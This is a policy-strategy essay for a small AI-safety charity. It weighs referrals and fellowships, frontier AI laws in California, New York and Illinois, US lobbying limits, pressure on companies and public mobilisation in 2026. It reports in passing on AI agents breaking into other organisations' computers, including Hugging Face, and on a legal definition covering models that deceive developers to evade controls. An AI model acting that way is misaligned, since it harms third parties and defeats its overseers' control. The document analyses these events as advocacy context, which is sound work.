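Bergal answers that people often become useful in less than a year, but this helps only if the level they start at still matters when they arrive. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS thought the level needed was rising. But the AI agents' failure in STABL's research test suggests that human researchers still have something to add. That result is weak evidence about 2028, though, and the commenter's 50% is only a guess.

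If the guess were right, research recruitment would produce half as many useful people. In the earlier worked example, halving the recruits lengthened the break-even horizon from 2.5 years to 3.5. The remaining half could also stop being useful early, once AI overtakes them too. A policy adviser or an operations manager might remain useful for longer, while people still make the decisions and organisations still need running. That is another reason for the example group to leave research training to MATS.

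### What three people can run

The example group could run three kinds of programme. The figures in the table are rough guesses for planning, and time in the last column is measured from the day the group starts.

| Programme | Staff time | Direct cost | Until a recruit is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | One day a week for six months | Almost nothing | About 6 months |
| Weekend workshop for 15 mid-career people | Six weeks of one person's time | $10,000 | 6 to 9 months |
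| Part-time local fellowship for six people | Four months of one person's time | $40,000 | 12 to 18 months |

Referrals should come first. The group would ask a few employers which posts have stayed open and why the last search failed, then look for someone suitable among the people it knows. It could spend an hour helping that person describe their experience in words the employer will recognise, and offer to vouch for them. Thomas-Walters cites 15 placements by 80,000 Hours in which the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. That is decent evidence that referrals can change who gets hired, although an employer might have found someone just as good by waiting.

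Suppose six months of referrals lead to one hire, with a 50% chance that the post would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. The work would break even on a horizon of about eight months. A fellowship that places three of its six participants would need a horizon of about two years to break even, assuming BlueDot's 19% share and an 18-month lag. More careful selection could shorten that, but not to less than the 18-month lag.

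The weekend workshop would help the group find people to refer. The group could invite 15 officials and former aides, explain the risks on the first day, and introduce them to three employers that are hiring on the second. Bergal's team wants to fund mid-career programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area and introductory workshops for policymakers, so a grant is possible. A dull or alarmist workshop could do harm, because the most capable guests have other options and, 80,000 Hours warns, may be the easiest to put off.

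A local fellowship makes sense only if the group finds supervisors before it recruits fellows. Each participant would take a BlueDot course, then spend a few months on a project for a named host, such as an evaluator or a legislative office. The group should offer only as many places as it has hosts. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, but far fewer fellowships existed then.

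The clearest sign of failure is that none of the group's recruits have found a job six months after a course ends, which is the period BlueDot uses and a fair one. But placements alone don't prove success, so whenever an employer hires a recruit, the group should ask who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done without this candidate. If employers would always have hired another good applicant, the group is only helping its own recruits compete for jobs.

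Recruits may also end up making AI more powerful. In its 2024 survey, MATS listed three alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them training models at Anthropic. A comment under Bergal's essay gives a more recent figure of eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. The commenter doubts that this does net harm, because the safety field is so much smaller that one more researcher there may offset many more in capabilities. Another commenter worried that a good deal of safety work also speeds up capabilities without solving the hardest problems. The group could record what work each recruit does, since an employer's name doesn't show whether that work advances safety or capabilities.

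A lack of mentors shows up earlier than either of these problems. Kidd calls mentors MATS's main client. They volunteer their time and choose whom they work with, and strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. If the example group can't find two people willing to give a fellow an hour a week, it should cancel the fellowship and keep making referrals. It should also take note if a host who supervised one fellow finds reasons not to take a second.

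## Advocating for regulation

Lobbying suits the example group's location and contacts, and a law can bind a company whose executives would ignore outside advice. But a law's requirements may not take effect until years after it is first proposed.

### How long a law takes

The table shows the progress of four laws from proposal to first legal duty. The EU AI Act covers many uses of AI across Europe. The other three, all state laws, apply to companies that train the most advanced models, known as frontier models. They mainly require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

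| Law | Proposed | Signed | First binding duty | Proposal to signature | Proposal to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 38 months | 45 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 2 months | 8 months |

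The California figures depend on which bill one counts from. BillTrack50's *CA SB53* dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* dates the governor's approval to 29 September. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. But Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces SB 53 to Senator Wiener's earlier bill, which was introduced in February 2024 and later vetoed. Counting from that introduction, the lag until SB 53 takes effect is 23 months. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill, and says it follows the recommendations of an expert group that the governor convened after his veto.

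Illinois has the opposite problem, because SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In May 2026 its sponsor filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced the text with rules on AI. The count in the table starts from that amendment, because nobody could have lobbied on the AI text before some version of it existed.

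With the example group's short weights, the planning horizon has a 75% chance of being longer than a lag of 22 or 23 months, and a 40% chance of being longer than the EU's lag of 45 months. With the wide weights, the chances are 87.5% and 70%.

The first duties also tend to be light. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to file a statement naming its main owners and some contacts. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, which might change how a company handles a dangerous model, start in January 2028, 20 months after the AI text appeared. In Europe, the first duties were bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, and the rules for general-purpose models followed six months later.

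All four of these bills became law, but most bills do not. A technology trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That count includes AI bills of every kind, so the rate for frontier safety bills could be quite different.

### What speeds a law up

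Illinois moved quickly because its legislators had a text they could largely copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the AI text appeared on 11 May, the Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May, the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, and the bill had cleared both houses by 29 May, 18 days after the text appeared. The leaders of both parties in the House sponsored the bill, and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, even though it added the country's first mandatory annual audits.

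A crisis can help too, but the evidence for this from 2026 is weaker than one might expect. Illinois passed its bill before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Four months later, after more incidents and two halts in training at OpenAI, Trahan was still rewriting it. The incidents have probably made a stronger bill possible, but they haven't yet led to a law.

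State legislatures are faster partly because fewer people have to agree. The EU's law needed the support of the European Parliament and most of the 27 national governments. A US federal law needs a majority of the House, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and a president who won't veto it.

### What slows it down

A law can be signed without its duties ever taking effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then postponed it to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 law's main duties never took effect. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

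The larger threat to state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and that cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The draft Great American AI Act would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are most of what the three state laws cover.

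None of this has become a federal statute, but the pressure has stopped at least one state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier safety law in 2026, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate. The fight did Fiefia no obvious harm with Republican voters, since he beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December he objected to a three-year pre-emption because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

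In November, Trahan proposed "floor" pre-emption instead, under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The full text isn't public, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

### What a small group can do at each stage

The Illinois Senate voted ten days after the AI text appeared. Anyone who wanted to change a clause needed the wording ready in advance and a senator willing to offer it. A small group can do this if it picks one clause and knows it well.

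The Illinois definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours, would be a good candidate for amendment. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The example group could draft a short sentence for legislators that adds unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

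Once a bill has a hearing, the group can find local witnesses, such as a hospital's head of computer security, who could describe what a week without patient records would be like. Testimony is most useful before a committee's leaders have made up their minds. Another witness would have made no difference by the time the Illinois committees approved SB 315 by 13–0 and 12–0.

The same is true of bringing constituents to undecided members. SB 53 first passed the California Senate 37–0, and almost nobody voted against SB 315. In those states, the people worth persuading were those who could schedule the bill for a vote and, in California, the governor, who had vetoed the previous bill. In Utah, they were the Senate's leaders. A group should therefore find out who can stop its bill before it asks 40 volunteers to write to anyone.

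A bill still needs defending after it passes, when the original campaigners may have moved on. The example group could watch for amendments, comment on an agency's guidance, and ask whether the agency has hired anyone to read the reports. In Illinois, members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents. A state group can also help protect other states' laws. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, and a group that knows its legislators could have found two or three more signatures in an afternoon.

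Finally, a group can prepare a proposal that has no chance of passing yet. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends drafting policies now so they are ready when an AI incident or a change of government creates demand. She also suggests measures that serve other goals as well, such as preparing for cyberattacks on essential services, provided the advocates sincerely support those goals and aren't using them as cover for something else. A two-page proposal with a draft clause and a willing sponsor might take the example group a week to write and a day every few months to update. It may never be used, but a group that starts writing after the incident will probably miss an 18-day window.

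### How much a charity may lobby

US tax law allows a charity to lobby as long as this isn't a "substantial part" of what it does. The law gives no exact figure. A charity can avoid the uncertainty by filing a one-page form to make the "501(h) election", named after a section of the tax code, which replaces the vague test with a spending limit. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its charitable work in a year, and smaller percentages above that. For the example group:

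20% × $300,000 = $60,000

It can spend up to a quarter of this, $15,000, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about particular legislation. A charity that goes over either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that regularly exceeds a limit by more than half can lose its tax exemption.

At about $55 an hour, $60,000 pays for nearly 1,100 hours of staff time, or 60% of one full-time job. The group can do more than that because some activities don't count towards the limit, including unpaid volunteers' time, balanced research that lets readers reach their own conclusions, testimony that a committee has requested in writing, and comments to an agency on how it should apply an existing law. Staff time spent asking regular volunteers to write to legislators counts towards the $60,000 limit but not the $15,000 one, because the tax rules treat people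 who give more than a nominal amount of time as members. The state will have its own rules on when staff must register as lobbyists.

A charity can't support or oppose any candidate for office, even if it has made the 501(h) election. The group's volunteers can campaign for whomever they like, but only in their own time and without using the group's name or money.

A group that wants to lobby without limit can set up a second type of nonprofit, a 501(c)(4). Gifts to one aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations won't or can't fund one. The extra accounts and fundraising probably aren't worth it for three people who would struggle to use 1,100 paid lobbying hours well.

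### Whether contacting legislators works

The best evidence on whether contacting legislators works comes from experiments that randomise which ones are contacted. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) studied a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire, in which supporters emailed a random selection of state House members. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points.

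*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a similar experiment in Michigan, in which constituents phoned legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Legislators who received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico voters about a proposed tax rebate and sent half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

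*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four other experiments, in which advocacy groups lobbied randomly chosen legislators in two states. The experiments found no sign that the lobbying changed legislators' positions. This may be because legislators care more about hearing from voters than from advocates, but the bills and states also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

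AI campaigns will probably have smaller effects than those in the positive studies. Those studies concerned fairly obscure bills that no large industry was spending money to influence. A member of New Hampshire's House represents only about 3,300 people and may notice a handful of emails, but a member of Congress whose office has already received thousands of messages about AI is less likely to notice a few more. A 12-point increase also changes the outcome only if the vote is close. If the example group's volunteers reached ten undecided members, they might gain one extra vote, which would not have changed the result in Illinois.

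Surveys of congressional staff are more encouraging. More than nine in ten staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, said that visits from constituents would have some influence on an undecided member. These answers are much weaker evidence than the experiments, because staff have an obvious reason to say that their office listens to voters, and the surveys don't measure how members voted.

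The evidence suggests the example group would do better to send a constituent rather than an employee to see an undecided legislator, and to write a few personal messages rather than hundreds of identical ones. None of the studies measured whether contact persuades a legislative leader to schedule a bill or a governor to sign it, and those decisions have mattered more for AI laws so far.

### The Center for AI Policy

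The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) in Washington, campaigned openly on catastrophic risks from AI for about two years before running out of money in 2025. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits, security rules for hardware and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier AI.

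CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides, about four a week. They organised eight briefings that reached more than 150 aides. They also organised a day when researchers from around the country showed policymakers some of the dangers in person. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills. One set of edits gave a safety office more powers, and another protected the budgets of safety officials. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

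Congress didn't pass the licensing proposal or anything like it. When asked whether the work had an impact, one former employee said nobody really knows. That is probably fair, because two years is a short time to build relationships in Washington, and an accepted edit matters only if the bill becomes law.

CAIP closed because it couldn't raise enough money, and former staff accept part of the blame. It hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders said these problems mattered more in their decisions than any general dislike of advocacy.

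But the former staff also blame the funders. They argue that good proposals need advocates to reach Congress. Like Dickens, they cite a ratio of three governance researchers to one advocate, though one of them thought five to one was closer. By a rough estimate from public grants, less than 3% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, though the true share could have been between 1% and 15%. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, but none trained advocates. The former staff said it makes little sense to spend nearly everything on further research if transformative AI might arrive within five years.

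Some funders argued that a mediocre advocacy group uses up time that policymakers might have given to a better one. CAIP's defenders answered that policymakers' interest in AI safety tends to grow with exposure. Their example was Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at CAIP's demonstration day and has since gone to other events on AI safety. Foster is only one example, and he may have been interested before he spoke there.

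Funders also worried that clumsy advocacy could turn AI safety into a party issue or produce a bad law. Former staff took this worry more seriously than the other, but thought it was a reason to hire carefully rather than to give advocacy so little money. One outside critic suspected that some funders had gone easy on AI companies because of financial and family ties to them. Another pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports PauseAI, had backed CAIP, so at least one large funder did not hesitate to support advocacy.

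A three-to-one ratio doesn't prove there are too few advocates, since a single well-drafted law may need years of research. The figures are also out of date, because AI safety donors spent tens of millions of dollars on elections in 2026. The shortage CAIP described is probably smaller in Washington now, though it may persist in state capitals.

### The 2026 elections and the new Congress

Leading the Future, the first large political committee for AI, started in August 2025 with money from Marc Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It supports light federal regulation. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a rival called Public First started a few months later to support stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million.

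By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 elections. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which makes its record look better. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such records can be misleading. Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry, claimed to have won about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

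The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. So Leading the Future defeated Bores despite spending less, but it may not have got the vote it wanted.

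The victory also cost Leading the Future money. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the committee reported no new donations in the third quarter. Meanwhile, Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Guardrails Alliance, a newer group on the opposing side backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October.

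Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, won seats in the House. Democrats will have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, though Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes.

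Even so, the Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. A strong federal law in 2027 is more likely than it was before the election, but a group with a one-year horizon shouldn't count on it.

States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. If the example group is in one of those six states, several people it knows may soon chair committees.

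### What could go wrong

AI safety could become one party's cause, which would make it very hard to find four Republican senators. Some Democrats already complain that Guardrails Alliance opposes members of their own party and could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate. CAIP's former staff argued that AI would become political with or without safety advocates, and that careful advocates could make this less damaging. The events of 2026 suggest they were right that AI would become political, but the issue doesn't yet divide neatly by party. A Republican White House opposed a Republican's bill in Utah, while Republicans and Democrats in Illinois passed one together. The example group can protect itself with fairly little effort by asking a legislator from each party to sponsor its clause, and by waiting if only one agrees. However, waiting could make it miss a session, and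 if timelines are short it may not get another.

Advocates may also succeed in passing a bad law. Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average, so a federal mistake could last longer than the planning horizon. CAIP's former staff suggested that a law could expire unless Congress renewed it. State laws are easier to change, as Colorado showed, but opponents can also undo the good ones. A weak law may do harm by making legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem. The highest fine in the Illinois law is $3 million per violation, at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue. Leicht's complaint that safety groups reject such compromises too readily also applies here, and a group has to decide in advance what it would accept.

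Hidden donors are a more avoidable problem. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees, passed them at least $5.5 million from people it hasn't named, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its best-known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the structure "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. The arrangement is legal and common in Washington, but legislators may still find it odd, because the group's first demand of AI companies is transparency. The example group could publish the names of all its larger donors and state whether any work for an AI company, which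 would take an hour.

### What is left for $300,000

The group's budget is less than half a percent of what Public First spent, and a charity can't spend any of it on candidates. The group would also achieve little by getting its state to copy the existing laws. Companies that operate nationwide already have to meet the standards of California, New York and Illinois, so a fourth identical law would mostly matter if one of those states weakened its own. Under Trahan's floor, the federal law would override any state law that was no stronger.

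A stronger clause is a better use of the group's time. If the state legislature meets from January, a bill that passes in the spring and takes effect the following January would bind companies about 13 months from now. On the short weights, that has a 75% chance of being soon enough. Before drafting anything, the group should call Secure AI Project, a national organisation that co-sponsored SB 53 and worked on the RAISE Act. If Secure AI Project already plans a bill in the state, the group can supply local witnesses and constituents, and its counterfactual share will depend on whether anyone else would have supplied them.

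State purchasing may be quicker. The original FRONTIER Act would have left states free to set conditions on the AI they buy. Within weeks, and without a vote in the legislature, a governor could order state agencies to buy AI only from companies that report break-ins by their agents. Because this isn't legislation, staff time spent on it wouldn't count towards the federal lobbying limit. However, a large AI company may not need one state's business and could decline to bid. The staff member who knows the legislators could start by asking the state's head of purchasing which AI companies the state already pays, how much, and when those contracts come up for renewal.

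## Pressing companies and mobilising the public

A company can change its behaviour much faster than a legislature can force it to. Anthropic needed nobody's vote to delay its next training run, whereas the quickest of the four AI laws took eight months to impose its first duty. On a one-year horizon, that difference could determine whether a change comes in time to matter. But a company can reverse its decision just as fast, so campaigners have to defend a promise after they win it.

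### How a company campaign works

A campaign needs a demand that a company could meet and outsiders could check. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague to meet or check. The example group could instead ask a developer to announce, within 72 hours, any break-in by its AI agents into another organisation's computers. The group might offer its state legislators a similar clause, but a company could adopt the policy next week. Outsiders could check at least some of the announcements against the victims' own accounts.

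The company also has to lose something by refusing. Customers can leave, investors can ask awkward questions and lawyers can sue. thezvi reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that California's attorney general has served the company with an investigative subpoena. Employees can resign, as Robert O'Callahan did from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. A single resignation rarely hurts a company much unless the public hears about it. The public heard about Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September, and thezvi treats it as the tipping point in politicians' interest.

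Companies can penalise staff for such protests. According to headlines in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), OpenAI fired three people who were trying to make its models easier to monitor, and companies added new clauses that gag employees. 80,000 Hours is campaigning on the issue, and the companies may describe these events differently.

If the company gives in, it should publish the promise with a start date, so that nobody can later argue about what it agreed to. Someone outside the company then has to check regularly that it is keeping the promise and have a response ready if it doesn't, such as telling the customers who backed the original demand.

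Suppose the example group joins a three-month campaign that has a 10% chance of changing a company's practice. On the short weights, an average of 3.05 years remains after the campaign, so it produces an expected 0.3 years or so of changed practice. If the company drops the practice after a year, the figure falls to about 0.09. The 10% is invented, but holding the company to its promise protects more than two-thirds of the campaign's value whatever the chance of success.

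Pressing a company to change its own policy isn't lobbying under US tax law, because it doesn't involve legislation. The group could spend unlimited staff time on this work without using any of its $60,000 lobbying limit.

### What the companies promised in 2026

In September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to "pace the frontier", according to *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The phrase doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed. Amodei's essay of 12 September was the starting point for a more concrete plan. He later promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve other models, which is at least specific enough that a violation would be clear.

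Some employees want to hold their chief executives to the agreement. Pamela Mishkin has organised a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff across the major companies, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to start a trade union focused on safety. Unlike a chief executive's essay, a union contract could bind a company. However, a new American union usually needs more than a year to win its first contract, and it might struggle to get that contract to cover decisions about training models.

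The promise to admit outside evaluators is easier to check. Anthropic made it in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. By the end of November, Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* was counting it among the movement's wins, because both companies had started letting independent evaluators see their work and test their models. Either company could presumably end the arrangement, and Anthropic has already used its control over what evaluators publish to redact part of METR's report.

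The September pledge may also have produced little of this access. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours was discussing their redacted report by 12 November, so they probably started by late August, before Amodei's essay appeared.

The White House accord of 29 September has the most signatories. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed up to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could do harm if the companies use it to argue that they don't need a law. A campaigner could still make some use of it by asking each company every month who its auditor is.

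Outside pressure may have contributed to these promises, but campaigners can't separate their own effect from other possible causes. Coxon resigned only days before Amodei's essay, and the accord followed weeks of public alarm. But the companies' own agents had also been breaking into other organisations all summer, government investigators were asking questions, and some executives may have been frightened by what they saw. The clearest case of pressure working is the political gift that Brockman cancelled after OpenAI's employees protested, which changed what he did with his money but not how OpenAI trains its models.

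### What happened to the egg pledges

Animal welfare groups have run this kind of campaign for much longer. From about 2015 they pressed restaurants, food manufacturers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens, often by threatening one well-known brand at a time with bad publicity. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States within ten years and did so about two years early.

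The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that runs these campaigns, reports that companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges due by 2024. The figure is self-reported and gives a pledge from a small restaurant chain the same weight as one from a national supermarket. Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, abandoned its target of selling only cage-free eggs by 2025. In 2024 only about 40% of American hens lived outside cages, far fewer than the pledges for 2025 required, and some of those hens were cage-free because of state laws rather than the campaigns.

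Even so, this is an impressive record for voluntary promises. There are several reasons to expect a lower rate from AI companies. An AI company that slows down may lose its lead, which is a greater loss than the little profit a restaurant gives up by buying more expensive eggs. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, whereas the egg campaigners had hundreds of companies to choose from and could start with the easy ones, then use each win to press the next.

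AI companies can also go back on their promises more easily than egg producers can. A farmer who has replaced cages with an open barn would have to pay to put them back, whereas an AI company can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon. Breaches by AI companies are harder to detect, because outsiders can trace eggs through suppliers and invoices but can't see whether a developer has resumed a training run.

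Finally, many egg pledges allowed five to ten years, at least as long as the longest horizon in the short weights. A demand for an AI company should therefore take effect within weeks and, where possible, require a step that is hard to undo, such as signing a contract that lets an evaluator publish its findings without the company's approval.

### Which harms move people to act

Companies and politicians respond more readily when many people are willing to act, but warning about human extinction, the risk that most worries AI safety groups, may be a poor way to recruit the public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58,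 damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

These scores are relative, so they don't mean that 14% of people would act on extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes only seconds. The trial took place four months before the Hugging Face attack, so a story about AI agents escaping their developers' control may seem more plausible now. Americans may also respond differently from Britons.

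A separate survey by the Seismic Foundation of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners had talked about extinction more during that time. In the autumn, the pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, according to thezvi. The questions and countries differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, events seem to have raised public concern more than years of campaign messages did.

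Talking about extinction doesn't appear to distract people from other harms. In experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate problems. A group can therefore be honest about both, though it shouldn't expect the larger risk to bring many people to a meeting.

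Campaigning on water and electricity bills might draw a crowd, but those people would want something other than AI safety. A data centre developer could satisfy them by paying for a new power line or building in the next county, and neither would make AI agents easier to control. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluation, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. Cathy Rogers, a consultant who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on the subject, thinks technical people underestimate what the public can understand.

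For the example group, the risk of a cyberattack on a local hospital is a good compromise. People can picture it, and it follows directly from something AI agents have already done. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists cyberattacks among the public's higher-ranking worries about AI. The group could test the idea by printing 500 leaflets about hospital cyberattacks and 500 about extinction, each with its own sign-up link, and handing them out at random. If 15 people sign up from one batch and five from the other, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that gap.

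### How much voters care

Polls from the 2026 election confirm that AI still ranks well below the issues that decide most votes. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported another survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

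Some polls can't measure how highly voters prioritise AI because they don't list it as an option. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* describes a CNN poll that asked voters to choose the nation's top issue from the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration.

Opinion is much firmer on data centres. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls also found big majorities against local ones. But people can oppose a nearby data centre because of its noise without having any view on how companies test their models.

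Rob Wiblin argues for public mobilisation in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. He says governments would act if they knew that voters cared enormously about careful AI development, and that politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. But he accepts that AI would have to become a country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third, before its government went as far as he wants.

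That is a large rise from 22nd. A small group can write a dated warning in a morning and make sure that officials in its state have it on file, though it can't change a national ranking.

### What protests have achieved

AI safety protests are still small. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest ever, in London in February 2026, which the organisers called a major step forward. Transformer reports that a month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to oppose the AI race. Many of their signs would have confused passers-by, and one demand was that chief executives agree to pause if everyone else did.

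In Pennsylvania, by contrast, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project did not go ahead. Signing is easier than marching, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The Pennsylvanians also had a local decision to oppose and officials who could refuse permission.

Opponents of data centres have had many such successes. Common Dreams' *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* reports that they blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that 833 local groups are now active. The article comes from the Climate Emergency Fund, which has given more than a third of its grants this year to groups planning campaigns on data centres and AI, so it has an interest in making the movement look strong. "Blocked or delayed" also covers everything from a cancellation to a postponed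 hearing. For AI safety, blocking a project helps only if it reduces the total computing power available to developers, and a company that finds another site is only delayed.

Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office because he had found a one-day protest too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressuring a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". The strike drew some attention, but DeepMind has continued to build more capable models.

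The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, will hold a march on Washington only if 100,000 people sign up first, according to Astral Codex Ten. The condition is meant to prevent a small turnout. Signing up takes little effort, and nobody has to travel unless many others have also pledged to come. But 100,000 is more than 300 times the crowd in London, and some people who sign up will stay at home.

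### Radical groups and violence

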